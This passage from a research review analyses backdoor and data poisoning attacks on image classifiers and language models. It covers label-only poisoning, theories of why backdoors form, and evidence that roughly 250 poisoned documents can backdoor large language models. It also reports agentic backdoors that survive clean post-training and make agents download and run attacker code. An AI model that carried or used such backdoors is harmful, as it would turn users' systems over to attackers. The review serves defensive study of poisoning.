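Khan and Abusaqer did not test neural networks or any share below 5%. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, give a related comparison for neural networks, using an attack that changes only the labels of the training images. The attacker optimizes the labels to push training in roughly the same direction as ordinary backdoor poisoning would. The aim was to make a network classify trucks as deer whenever a faint wave pattern covered the image.

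With 500 wrong labels, or 1% of CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.7% and the attack succeeded on 87% of triggered trucks. With 1,000, accuracy fell to 90.7% and success rose to 99.4%. An attack that relabelled randomly chosen trucks required about ten times as many wrong labels to work.

These wrong labels reduce accuracy nearly as much as random ones do. At a rate of 3%, they lowered it by 2.5 points, close to the one point per 1% that Mallinar and colleagues saw with random label noise. When Jha and colleagues instead put the trigger on the poisoned images in the usual way, a network kept 93.9% accuracy, compared with 94.1% for a ResNet-18 trained on correct labels, and the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. A visible trigger seems to protect clean accuracy because it lets the network separate the mislabelled images from the rest.

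The label-only attack is also hard to explain if poison acts only near its own training examples. No training image contained the wave pattern, yet the wrong labels changed the network's answer on new images that did. Simple resemblance doesn't explain this, because relabelling the images whose pixels best matched the pattern worked no better than relabelling random trucks. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) found that 203 of 1,500 labels changed by this attack belonged to pictures of something other than a truck. However, when the trigger was only three altered pixels, 1,500 wrong labels gave a success rate of just 30%.

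In a language-model experiment, the poison worked only after the researchers added clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) used a "teacher" model, instructed to answer in German, to write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The same model wrote lists for other users without that instruction. A "student" model trained only on Michael's lists still answered in English. After training on both sets of lists, it answered in German when a prompt contained the name Michael and in English for other names. There is no obvious way for clean examples elsewhere to create a spike, though they might narrow one. They could easily help a model learn a rule, since the contrast between users shows that the name matters.

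A rule that works across many images may still be sensitive to changes in the trigger. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, moved a small trigger patch after training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the patch in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right corner, but not in the bottom corners. This pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Altered triggers generally worked better when a larger share of the training data was poisoned.

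### How early models fit the poison

Researchers measure learning speed by tracking the loss, the quantity that training reduces, separately for clean and poisoned examples. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) did this for nine attacks, each of which poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. In all nine, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training set). For six attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It fell faster for more successful attacks.

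By contrast, the network in Mallinar and colleagues' regression task learned the overall pattern first and memorized the noise later. So for these attacks, the timing clearly favours the view that the network learns a rule rather than memorizing each poisoned example. But the timing describes the average poisoned image, and Li and colleagues note that some still had a high loss when most did not. By about epoch 20, many clean images had a low loss too. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) likewise found that most of the examples with the lowest loss after training were poisoned, but that some clean ones had similar losses.

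*BackdoorBench* repeated the measurement with different poison shares and trigger strengths. The network usually learned poisoned images faster than clean ones, and the gap grew with more poison or a stronger trigger. The exceptions involved the small patch from the original BadNets attack, where the loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned images, although the backdoor worked well in the end. The suggested reason is that random changes to the images during training, such as cropping, can damage a small patch. Li and colleagues had turned such changes off. These exceptions don't support the spike account, since a model can also learn a rule more slowly than the clean data.

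The same comparison also measured how similar the directions are in which different training examples push the weights. For an attack that blends a pattern into the whole image, these directions were much more similar among poisoned images than among clean ones at every poison share and trigger strength tested. Part of that similarity comes from the label, which was the same for all the poisoned images but varied among the clean ones.

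When poison was scarce or the trigger weak, the network was more likely to fit a poisoned image in one epoch and get it wrong in the next. It forgot poisoned images less often than clean ones only when there was enough poison and the trigger was strong enough. This is roughly what we would expect if the network shifts gradually from fitting the poison as spikes to fitting it as a rule, as in the regression example. But the change can be abrupt. In an attack that keeps the labels correct, the 500 images with the lowest early loss were all clean at a poison share of 5% and all poisoned at 10%.

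In *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023), a network may have learned a trigger rule late in training. The paper's method gradually reduces a network's ability to fit its training data, so that it learns the main patterns without later memorizing wrong labels. The experiment put a trigger on 100 training images, or 0.2% of CIFAR-100. A small local trigger succeeded almost every time with ordinary training and never with the new method, while clean accuracy was about the same. If the network had learned the trigger in the first few epochs, a restriction that tightened later should have come too late to prevent it. So a small group of poisoned examples can perhaps look like noise for much of training and still produce a backdoor that works on new images. In that case, late learning alone would be weak evidence for spikes.

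In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) deliberately disrupted the ordinary connection between images and classes. They trained a network on poisoned data together with a small set of clean images that had random labels, and gave the random labels a large weight. The network failed to fit most of the clean examples but still fitted most of the poisoned ones. If it had been memorizing each poisoned image by its individual details, it should have had about as much trouble with those as with the clean images.

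However, a network doesn't learn every trigger it sees. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, raised the weight of the poisoned examples from zero to its normal level and measured how quickly the loss fell on new triggered inputs. The loss fell faster with more poison, larger triggers and weaker regularization (a penalty on complicated solutions). Some strongly regularized models classified clean images accurately but hardly learned the backdoor. This agrees with Manoj and Blum's result that limiting the size of a model's weights can leave it unable to learn a second rule.

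### Training with less of the poison

If poisoned examples teach a rule, adding more should make little difference once there are enough to learn it. Li and colleagues also trained networks with different shares of poisoned data, and four of six attacks succeeded nearly every time with only 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. That is 250 images, compared with 5,000 in the learning-speed experiment, so for those four attacks, 19 out of 20 poisoned images could have been left out with little effect. Two of the attacks, Trojan and Dynamic, can work with only 50 or 100 images.

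Khaddaj and colleagues found a similar plateau when they trained models on random halves of a poisoned data set. Neither experiment removed one image at a time, which would be the cleanest test. But if the poisoned images created only isolated spikes, there would be no plateau, because removing an image would also remove its effect.

### Attacks on a single image

Spikes explain targeted attacks much better, where the attacker cares about only one known input. One spike suffices if it is wide enough to cover that input.

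In the regression example, suppose the attacker adds one example labelled −1 whose tail coordinates have correlation c with the target's. To fit it, the model has to lower its prediction there by 2, which lowers its prediction for the target by 2c. If c is above one half, a target that started at +1 ends up below zero. The prediction for an unrelated input changes by about 0.02. If the target is one of 10,000 test images, measured accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points; otherwise it doesn't fall. Removing the poisoned example would undo the attack. Benign overfitting explains all of this without assuming that the model has learned a general rule.

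The attacker may not need to alter the training images. Jha and colleagues point out that attacks on clean test images, unlike most backdoor attacks, were already known to work by changing only the training labels.

Two different photographs rarely have closely matching pixels, so attackers often try to match images in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an image before assigning a label. One such attack, feature collision, slightly alters an image so that its representation moves close to the target's, while a person still sees the original object. Li and colleagues measured how quickly the network learned the poisoned images from nine attacks, and it learned those from feature collision more slowly than those from most of the others.

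### A local bump in the learned representation

Closeness in the representation may also reconcile spikes with rules. If a network gives all triggered images nearly the same representation, a change that is local there will affect images that look nothing alike. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, works this out for kernel ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples,

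f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y.

Here n is the number of training examples and λ sets the strength of the ridge penalty. Suppose that m poisoned examples with label y* sit at practically the same point, that each has similarity k to itself and to the others, and that other examples have little influence there. The poisoned examples are interchangeable, so they all get the same coefficient a. The equation for any one of them is

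nλa + kma = y*,

which gives a = y*/(nλ + km). Adding up the m coefficients gives y* times the "gain",

m / (nλ + km).

A new triggered input whose similarity to the cluster is k₀ therefore moves by k₀ × y* × m/(nλ + km).

If k and k₀ are 1 and nλ is 10, one poisoned example moves the prediction 9% of the way to the attacker's label, ten move it 50% and a hundred move it 91%. The hundredth example adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. The formula has the same form as mt/(mt + N) in the linear example, where the trigger's squared length takes the place of k and the tail takes the place of the penalty. When λ is zero, the model interpolates and the gain is 1/k for any m, so one poisoned example has as much effect as a thousand, provided that new triggered inputs land on the same point.

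How close they have to be depends on the kernel. For the common choice

k(x, x′) = exp(−r²/2ℓ²),

r is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades. If r is a tenth of ℓ, the similarity is 0.995 and the poison has almost its full effect. If r equals ℓ, it is 0.61, and at three times ℓ it is 0.01. Granziol calls the case in which r is much smaller than ℓ the "near-clone" regime. The prediction there is nearly flat, because a triggered input sits close to the top of a broad bump.

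Granziol poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a small L-shaped trigger and examined the representation just before a deep network's final layer. For the nine classes other than the target, the average clean image was 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's average clean image. Adding the trigger reduced this distance to between 1.1 and 1.8 units. Triggered images of each class were also about 10% to 60% less spread out than clean ones.

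So triggered images move closer together, but not to a single point. The spreads Granziol reports imply that two triggered images of the same class are typically still about 1.4 to 2.4 units apart. Whether that counts as close depends on ℓ, which nobody measured for this network. At a distance of 1.5 units, the similarity is 0.96 if ℓ is 5 and 0.32 if ℓ is 1. Granziol acknowledges that how this remaining spread affects the theory is an open question.

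Some of the closeness would appear under any explanation. The final layer is a linear classifier, so images that the network confidently assigns to the same class tend to have similar representations just before that layer. But the trigger also moved the representations of images from the target class, which already had the attacker's label. Their average shifted by 1.9 units and their spread fell by more than half. This suggests that the triggered images form a separate group near the target class.

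Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, also found groups of triggered images within a network's representation. But they estimated that a poisoned image's representation held more information about the original picture than a clean image's did. A poisoned image's representation should have held very little if all triggered images had collapsed to nearly one point.

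Granziol's formula also assumes that triggered images are grouped together. Kernel regression describes very wide networks only in the lazy regime, so something else must group triggered trucks with triggered birds, and in a real network that is presumably feature learning. But a network that maps every triggered image to the same region has already learned to detect the trigger, so the near-clone account is a form of the rule account, in which a general detector feeds a local response.

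Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, tested what happens without that grouping. They trained most of a network on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with the labels removed, so it learned a representation from the images alone. They then froze this part and trained the final layers with all the labels, including the wrong ones. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) points out that a small trigger barely changes a picture. The representation should therefore be nearly the same with and without the trigger. Poisoned images did end up near clean images of their true class, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 5.2% for the BadNets patch and from 98% to 12% for a pattern blended into the whole image.

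With this representation, the poison acted much like ordinary label noise, but the experiment changed more than the grouping. Label-free training heavily crops and recolours images, which can damage the trigger. Clean accuracy also fell from 94.9% to about 82%, partly because most of the network was frozen.

Removing the labels does not always prevent the grouping. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) attacked the same label-free training method, SimCLR, by choosing which images received the trigger, and the trained network mapped triggered images to nearly the same place. A network can therefore learn to group triggered images from the choice of images alone.

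## Does the theory reach language models that see each document once?

The image classifiers in these experiments went through their training sets many times, often until they fitted nearly every label. Large language models do most of their learning in pretraining, where they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. They usually see each document about once and never come close to fitting the collection exactly. The theorems about interpolation therefore don't cover them, and an explanation of how they absorb poisoned examples can't depend on an exact fit.

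### Why pretraining stops short of an exact fit

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the actual next token had probability p, the loss at that position is −log₂ p bits, which is zero when p is 1 and one bit when p is 1/2. A model that interpolated its training text would have an average loss close to zero on that text.

In a single pass, the model predicts each document before it has learned anything from it. Its training loss is therefore a test loss, which can't fall below the uncertainty in the text. Even a model with a perfect knowledge of English couldn't reliably predict which town comes after "She was born in". The model might retain the town afterwards, but it gets only one update to learn it.

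Language models may see a document more than once. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), a Google report on a small language model, documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times in the training mixture, and none appeared more than seven times. Developers sometimes repeat scarce material more often. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) gives the example of SmolLM2, whose progress levelled off early when its developers made about ten passes over mathematics data.

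Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can come much closer to interpolation. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions to reasoning problems, always for 51,200 steps. The top prediction of Olmo3, a 7-billion-parameter model, matched 75.7% of the training tokens after one pass over 51,200 solutions, and practically all of them after 32 passes over 1,600 solutions. The average score on three hard reasoning benchmarks rose from 17.2% to 38.8%, even though the loss on held-out solutions got worse. Much of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers.

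An exact fit was sometimes harmful. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, scored 29.1% after eight passes but 12.4% after 128, by which point it was training on only 400 different solutions. Poisoning doesn't need that many passes. Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors by fine-tuning for a single pass.

### How much a language model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small language models on random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives one of these sequences a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, a compression program could use the model to encode the sequence in 200 bits, so the model must hold the other 504. The total stored across all sequences rose with the size of the training set until it levelled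 off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

On real text, the models memorized individual sequences until they reached capacity, then memorized less of each one as the training set grew. With enough text, they completed training sequences word for word only about as often as unseen ones.

Other measurements differ. Tan, Du and Feng measured 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all the weights of a small model, and 2.0 to 3.4 bits when they trained only a small add-on to a frozen model (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, 2026). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels.

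How much a model memorizes depends heavily on how often it sees the data. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite an earlier experiment with invented biographies, in which models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues trained long enough for about 250 passes over their largest random data set, and the model still stored only a little over half of what it could hold. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is therefore best read as an upper limit for a model that makes a single pass.

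Basareh and colleagues dispute that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They looked for the smallest model that could memorize a given number of random facts, up to 49,920, and found that its width had to grow only with the logarithm of that number. But they counted only the parameters outside the embedding table, which has one row for every entity and relation. In their experiments this table grew with the number of facts, so the whole model still grew at least in proportion to the number of facts.

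### A capacity calculation for 13 billion parameters

The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion parameters. Its training text contained 260 billion tokens, of which 420,000 came from 250 poisoned documents. Suppose that even the best possible predictor would face 2 bits of uncertainty per token. An interpolating model has to store all the noise in its labels, as Nikolaou showed, and for a language model the labels are the next tokens. This gives the following comparison:

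| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable content of the training text, at 2 bits per token | 520 billion |
| Every bit of every parameter, at 16 bits each | 208 billion |
| Measured capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter | 47 billion |
| Poisoned text, if all 420,000 tokens were random | 7.4 million |

This model's estimated capacity is about 9% of what an exact fit would require. The estimate is extrapolated from Morris and colleagues' measurements of models with at most 20 million parameters. But the text would not fit even if the model used all 16 bits of every parameter, so the model is not overparameterized for its training text, despite its size.

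Many models are even further from an exact fit. The 13-billion-parameter model had 20 tokens of training text per parameter, but *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) gives a figure as high as 60,000 for small models that developers train longer to make them cheap to run.

The poison, by contrast, would fit easily. The attack taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger, and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. Each random token carries 17.6 bits, so those in all the poisoned documents would carry about 2.9 million bits, or 0.006% of the model's capacity. Even if all 420,000 poisoned tokens were random, they would carry 7.4 million bits, or 0.016%.

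So the model has enough capacity to store every poisoned document word for word, but the backdoor only requires it to learn the rule "after the trigger, output noise". That rule is the same regardless of which noise the attackers drew.

A model that had memorized the poisoned documents would have a training loss near zero on their gibberish and could recite it. A model that had instead learned the rule perfectly would give every token in the vocabulary equal probability, so its loss on the gibberish would stay at 17.6 bits per token, about as far from interpolation as possible.

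The rule can still reduce the loss a lot, because a model trained on ordinary text predicts noise worse than chance. Before Tan and colleagues trained their small model on random sequences, it needed 1,165 bits to encode 64 random tokens that contained only 704 bits of information. Learning to predict noise at chance level would have saved about 7 bits per token without the model storing anything about a particular sequence.

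### The best predictor for a mixture of clean and poisoned text

To see what remains of the theory without interpolation, suppose that a share ε of the training documents is poisoned. Let P be the distribution of clean text and Q the distribution of poisoned text. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. For a context c (the text so far) and a next token w, the best prediction is therefore

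(1 − r) × P(w | c) + r × Q(w | c), with r = εQ(c) / (εQ(c) + (1 − ε)P(c)).

Here r is the chance that a document beginning with c is poisoned. It is the same kind of fraction that Wang and colleagues derived for classifiers.

If c contains a trigger that never occurs in clean text, P(c) is zero and r is 1, so the best predictor follows the poison completely, however small ε is. If c contains no trigger and looks like ordinary text, r is about ε, and the best predictor follows the clean distribution almost exactly.

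The cost to clean text has a simple upper limit. The best predictor gives a whole document d the probability (1 − ε)P(d) + εQ(d), which is at least (1 − ε)P(d). Its total loss on a clean document is therefore at most

−log₂(1 − ε)

bits higher than that of the best predictor for clean text alone. If one document in a million is poisoned, this is 1.4 millionths of a bit for the entire document. If half of them are poisoned, it is still only one bit.

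A backdoor can therefore be the correct fit to a poisoned distribution, without any overfitting. The best predictor would do just as well on new documents from the same mixture as on its training documents. This supports the third account, in which the model learns a second rule for inputs that never appear in clean data. The small share of poison makes the drop in accuracy even smaller, but the drop would be small with a larger share too.

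The calculation also implies that a fixed number of poisoned documents should stop being enough once the trigger appears more often in clean text than in those documents. Suppose the trigger appears once in every 10 billion tokens of clean text. In 260 billion tokens it would occur about 26 times, and 250 poisoned documents would account for 91% of its appearances. In 15 trillion tokens it would occur about 1,500 times, and the same 250 documents would account for only 14%. The best predictor would then mostly follow the trigger with ordinary text.

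Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, make a related argument about the gibberish that developers accidentally collect from the web. They assume that no context appears in both clean text and noise, and show that a small enough proportion of noise leaves the best model unchanged. They also trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, on 8 billion tokens of web text with random tokens added. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when 5% of the data was noise and by about 1% when 20% was. Part of this increase arose because the noisy runs saw less clean text in the same number of steps.

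The loss doesn't capture every kind of damage. In one of Ru and colleagues' runs, the noise came from a narrow range of tokens and was easier to learn. The loss on clean text was lower than with uniform noise, but simple classifiers built on the model's internal features averaged 69.8% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the model trained on clean text.

Real models also lose more than the ideal predictor would. For a document of 1,000 tokens at 2 bits each, a 1% increase in loss is 20 bits, while 20% noise would add at most a third of a bit to the ideal predictor's loss. The ideal predictor can treat every context separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) show that if the loss is a smooth function of these shared parameters, a small share ε of poison moves them by an amount proportional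 to ε. Since the clean loss is flat at its minimum, it rises only in proportion to ε², like the accuracy loss in Seddik and Seddik's small model.

The pretraining runs by Halder and colleagues did not follow this rule. The damage grew as a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. These runs used random poison without a backdoor, and in larger shares than most attack studies use.

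### Why so few examples are enough

The mixture argument describes the model that training would produce with unlimited text. It doesn't explain why one pass over 250 poisoned documents produces that model, or one close to it. In those documents, the trigger follows 250 particular openings. A model could fit them by responding to the openings, and the trigger would then have no effect in a new prompt.

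Memorized text behaves differently from this backdoor. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, repeating some of them up to 256 times. For the same number of copies, models memorized the inserted text less well when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. The final model had forgotten copies that appeared only in the first quarter of training. Some tests detected a single copy, but for one set of passages, word-for-word recall began to improve only at 16 copies. A model that sees each gibberish document once is therefore unlikely to store much of it exactly.

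If the backdoor depended on such memories, more clean text should have weakened it too. Yet 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well in all of Souly and colleagues' models. In most of that comparison, larger model size could have offset the effect of more clean text, because the two increased together and Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorize from fewer copies. But Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean text fourfold at each of their two smallest model sizes, and the attack was still about as effective.

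However, inserted examples don't always teach a rule. Memorizing test questions rarely helped Wei and colleagues' models with other questions from the same test. On WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers, models that had trained on one sentence did worse on its partner than on completely new sentences. A spike around the memorized sentence would have this effect if it were just wide enough to cover the partner too.

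The backdoor may need few examples because the model has so little to learn. Web text already contains gibberish, so the model can probably produce it before the attack and only has to learn to connect it to the trigger. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it doesn't directly push the model to undo that connection. This explanation is plausible, but we can't use the mixture argument to calculate how many poisoned documents the backdoor needs.

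### Feldman's case for memorization

The mixture argument makes memorization look unnecessary. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a good learner can't avoid it. Feldman measures how far a learner has memorized the label of example i by

P(correct on i when i is in the training set) − P(correct on i when it is left out),

where "correct" means agreeing with the label in the data, even if that label is wrong. The difference is large when a model fits an example that it could not have predicted from the others.

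Many natural categories have a long tail. Pictures of birds, for example, include a few common kinds of scene and many rare ones. In a training set of n examples, some kinds appear only once. Some of these have a true frequency of around 1/n, so they will come up again in testing, and memorizing the single example helps. Others are so rare that memorizing them is useless. A learner that has seen one example of each kind can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to memorize both to get the useful ones right.

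Feldman proves that failing to fit a training example that is the only one of its kind adds to a learner's expected error. In one calculation, there are n = 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of input, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Each one-of-a-kind example left unfitted then adds about 0.47/n to the expected error. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind, so a learner that fitted none of them would have an error seven or eight percentage points above the best possible.

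The argument doesn't require the model to interpolate, and it extends to wrong labels as long as the label in the data is still the best prediction available to the learner. If a mislabelled example resembles many correctly labelled ones, the learner can predict the right label from those, and memorizing the mistake may do harm. A document with an unfamiliar trigger has no similar correctly labelled examples, so in the training data it looks like the first report of a rare fact.

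By Feldman's measure, a model that has learned the gibberish rule has hardly memorized any single poisoned document, because it would have learned the same rule from the other 249. The argument applies more directly to attacks that use one or two documents. But it may also partly explain why 250 are enough, since training methods that can pick up facts from a handful of mentions should also be able to pick up a trigger from 250.

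Later evidence from language models broadly supports the view that limiting memorization reduces a model's knowledge. VaultGemma's developers trained it with differential privacy, which caps the influence of each training sequence and adds random noise to the updates. They could not detect any memorized text in the finished model. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. The gap was only three points on a test of social common sense. However, Gemma 3 also benefited from newer training methods. VaultGemma also scored 22 points lower on a test of everyday sentence completion, so its losses were not limited to rare facts.

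Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles about AI products that did not exist when it was first trained. They asked it to write such articles and checked its claims automatically. After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of the claims were correct. After fine-tuning with a strict privacy limit, 31.6% were correct, no better than the 32.9% before fine-tuning. In further experiments, models trained with differential privacy learned a fact only if it recurred several times.

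Halder and colleagues trace their fractional exponents to a similar conflict between learning from rare examples and resisting poison. In their simplified model, rare, extreme examples carry part of the signal, and the learner caps the influence of every example. A high cap preserves that signal but gives each poisoned example more influence. Under the best cap, the damage depends on q, a number that describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. When q is 4 and training examples are plentiful compared with the number of coordinates, the damage grows as ε^1.5, so reducing the poison by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 1,000. When the number of coordinates grows in proportion to the number of examples, the damage grows as ε^(2/3), and the same reduction in poison reduces the damage by a factor of only about 22.

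## How many poisoned documents it takes, and what happens to clean performance

Researchers used to describe the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted backdoors in language models by poisoning 0.1% of their pretraining text. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. The study used the same amount of text for models of every size, but developers normally train larger models on more. If an attack always needed a fixed percentage, the largest models would be the hardest to poison because they would require the most poisoned documents.

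### Seventy-two pretrained models

Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination with three random seeds.

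The backdoor was the same one used in the capacity calculation, which makes a model produce gibberish when it sees the trigger. The test compared the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 unseen openings, with and without the trigger. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits per token, so it is high for text that is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size and every amount of training text. With 100 documents, the attack always failed.

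The smallest models give the clearest evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents in 600-million-parameter models trained on 6 billion tokens, where poison made up about 0.0028% of the text. It worked with 250 poisoned documents in models of the same size trained on 24 billion tokens, even though poison made up only about 0.0018% of the text.

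The three counts are far apart, though, so the successes and failures would look the same if the attack needed 110 documents in 6 billion tokens and 240 in 260 billion. Tracking the backdoor during training gives finer evidence. Models of different sizes that had seen the same number of poisoned documents responded to the trigger about equally strongly, especially in the runs with 500. "Near-constant" is therefore a fair description over this range, but the number needed could still increase slowly.

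### Other mixtures and other behaviours

To vary the mixture with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training an open 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from halfway through its pretraining. They trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. They varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many examples in a poisoned batch (the group of examples used for one update of the weights) had the trigger and how often such batches occurred. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on, even though runs with a lower poison share had processed far more clean text by the time they reached the same number.

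Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, so 500 examples in one batch would have less effect than 500 spread over many. When every example in a batch was poisoned, attack success became high after about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples. This held early in pretraining, halfway through and near the end, although the model near the end had seen four times as much clean text as the early one.

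Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, some of which taught it to answer in German after the trigger. In all three cases, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to get past 80% success. They fitted the results with the formula

attack success = (2/n)^(0.9^m),

where n is the number of training examples and m is the poison count. For 80% success, the required m is proportional to ln(ln(n/2)/0.223), which is 3.33 when n is 1,000 and 3.88 when n is 100,000. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the required count by about 17%. If the share mattered, it would rise a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so this one is not a safe guide to much larger data sets.

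Training settings had a bigger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned documents needed from 90 to 20.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger and refuse those that didn't. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But for every poisoned example, the training set also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Only the number of harmless instructions varied independently of the poison, so we can't tell from this experiment what would happen with a hundred times as many of these refusals, or with none.

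### Benchmarks, similar phrases and further training

Souly and colleagues compared one of the poisoned Pythia models with the original on eight standard benchmarks. The largest difference was one percentage point, on a logic test, and the average difference was less than a tenth of a point.

Fine-tuning lowered Llama's performance more than the poison did. On a set of easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, a model fine-tuned on clean data scored 50%, and one fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 scored 75%. Part of the drop came from the fine-tuned models explaining an answer instead of giving its letter. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model did better than the clean one because its training data was more varied. The original model refused 6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 29% for the clean fine-tuned model and 39%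 for the poisoned one. With about 100 questions per test, the ten-point gap between the two fine-tuned models could be due to chance.

Phrases that resemble the trigger are a more informative test. Near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with such a phrase on which the model behaves normally, was 93% for the poisoned Llama model. In the Pythia runs with fully poisoned batches, it fell somewhat, while accuracy on prompts without such a phrase did not. It then recovered quickly during further training on clean text. The model seems to have learned a rule that was too broad at first and later narrowed. Isolated spikes around the poisoned documents would not have affected new prompts with a similar phrase.

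Further clean training also slowly weakened the backdoor. In one Pythia run, attack success fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean updates. Backdoors that initially worked equally well faded at different speeds, depending on how the poisoned data had been distributed across batches. In the Llama experiment, when all the poisoned data came at the start, attack success fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

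This fading makes it more surprising that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, about a billion tokens of clean text separate each poisoned document from the next. In the 600-million-parameter runs on 12 billion tokens, the gap is about 48 million tokens. If each clean token made the model forget a fixed fraction of what it had learned about the trigger, the longer gaps should have made the attack much weaker. Either the forgetting slows down, as the logarithmic decay suggests, or larger models forget less.

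The order of training also matters in other ways. Twenty poisoned examples could plant a backdoor in Llama when they came at the beginning of fine-tuning, but not when they came at the end, after the harmless instructions. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, and no theory that considers only the number of examples of each kind explains it well.

### Backdoors that survive clean post-training

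Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor during and right after pretraining, but developers train a model much further before they release it. Hu, Hu and colleagues followed backdoors through that later training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands, in three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

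The attack succeeded when the agent wrote a command to download and run the attacker's program. One trigger was a string of rare characters in material that came with the user's request, such as a chat message or a log. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur in a perfectly ordinary request. The table shows attack success after all three stages, averaged over three random seeds, with the range in brackets:

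| Trigger and measure | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, at least one success in 32 attempts | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |
| File path, average single attempt | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, at least one success in 32 attempts | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |
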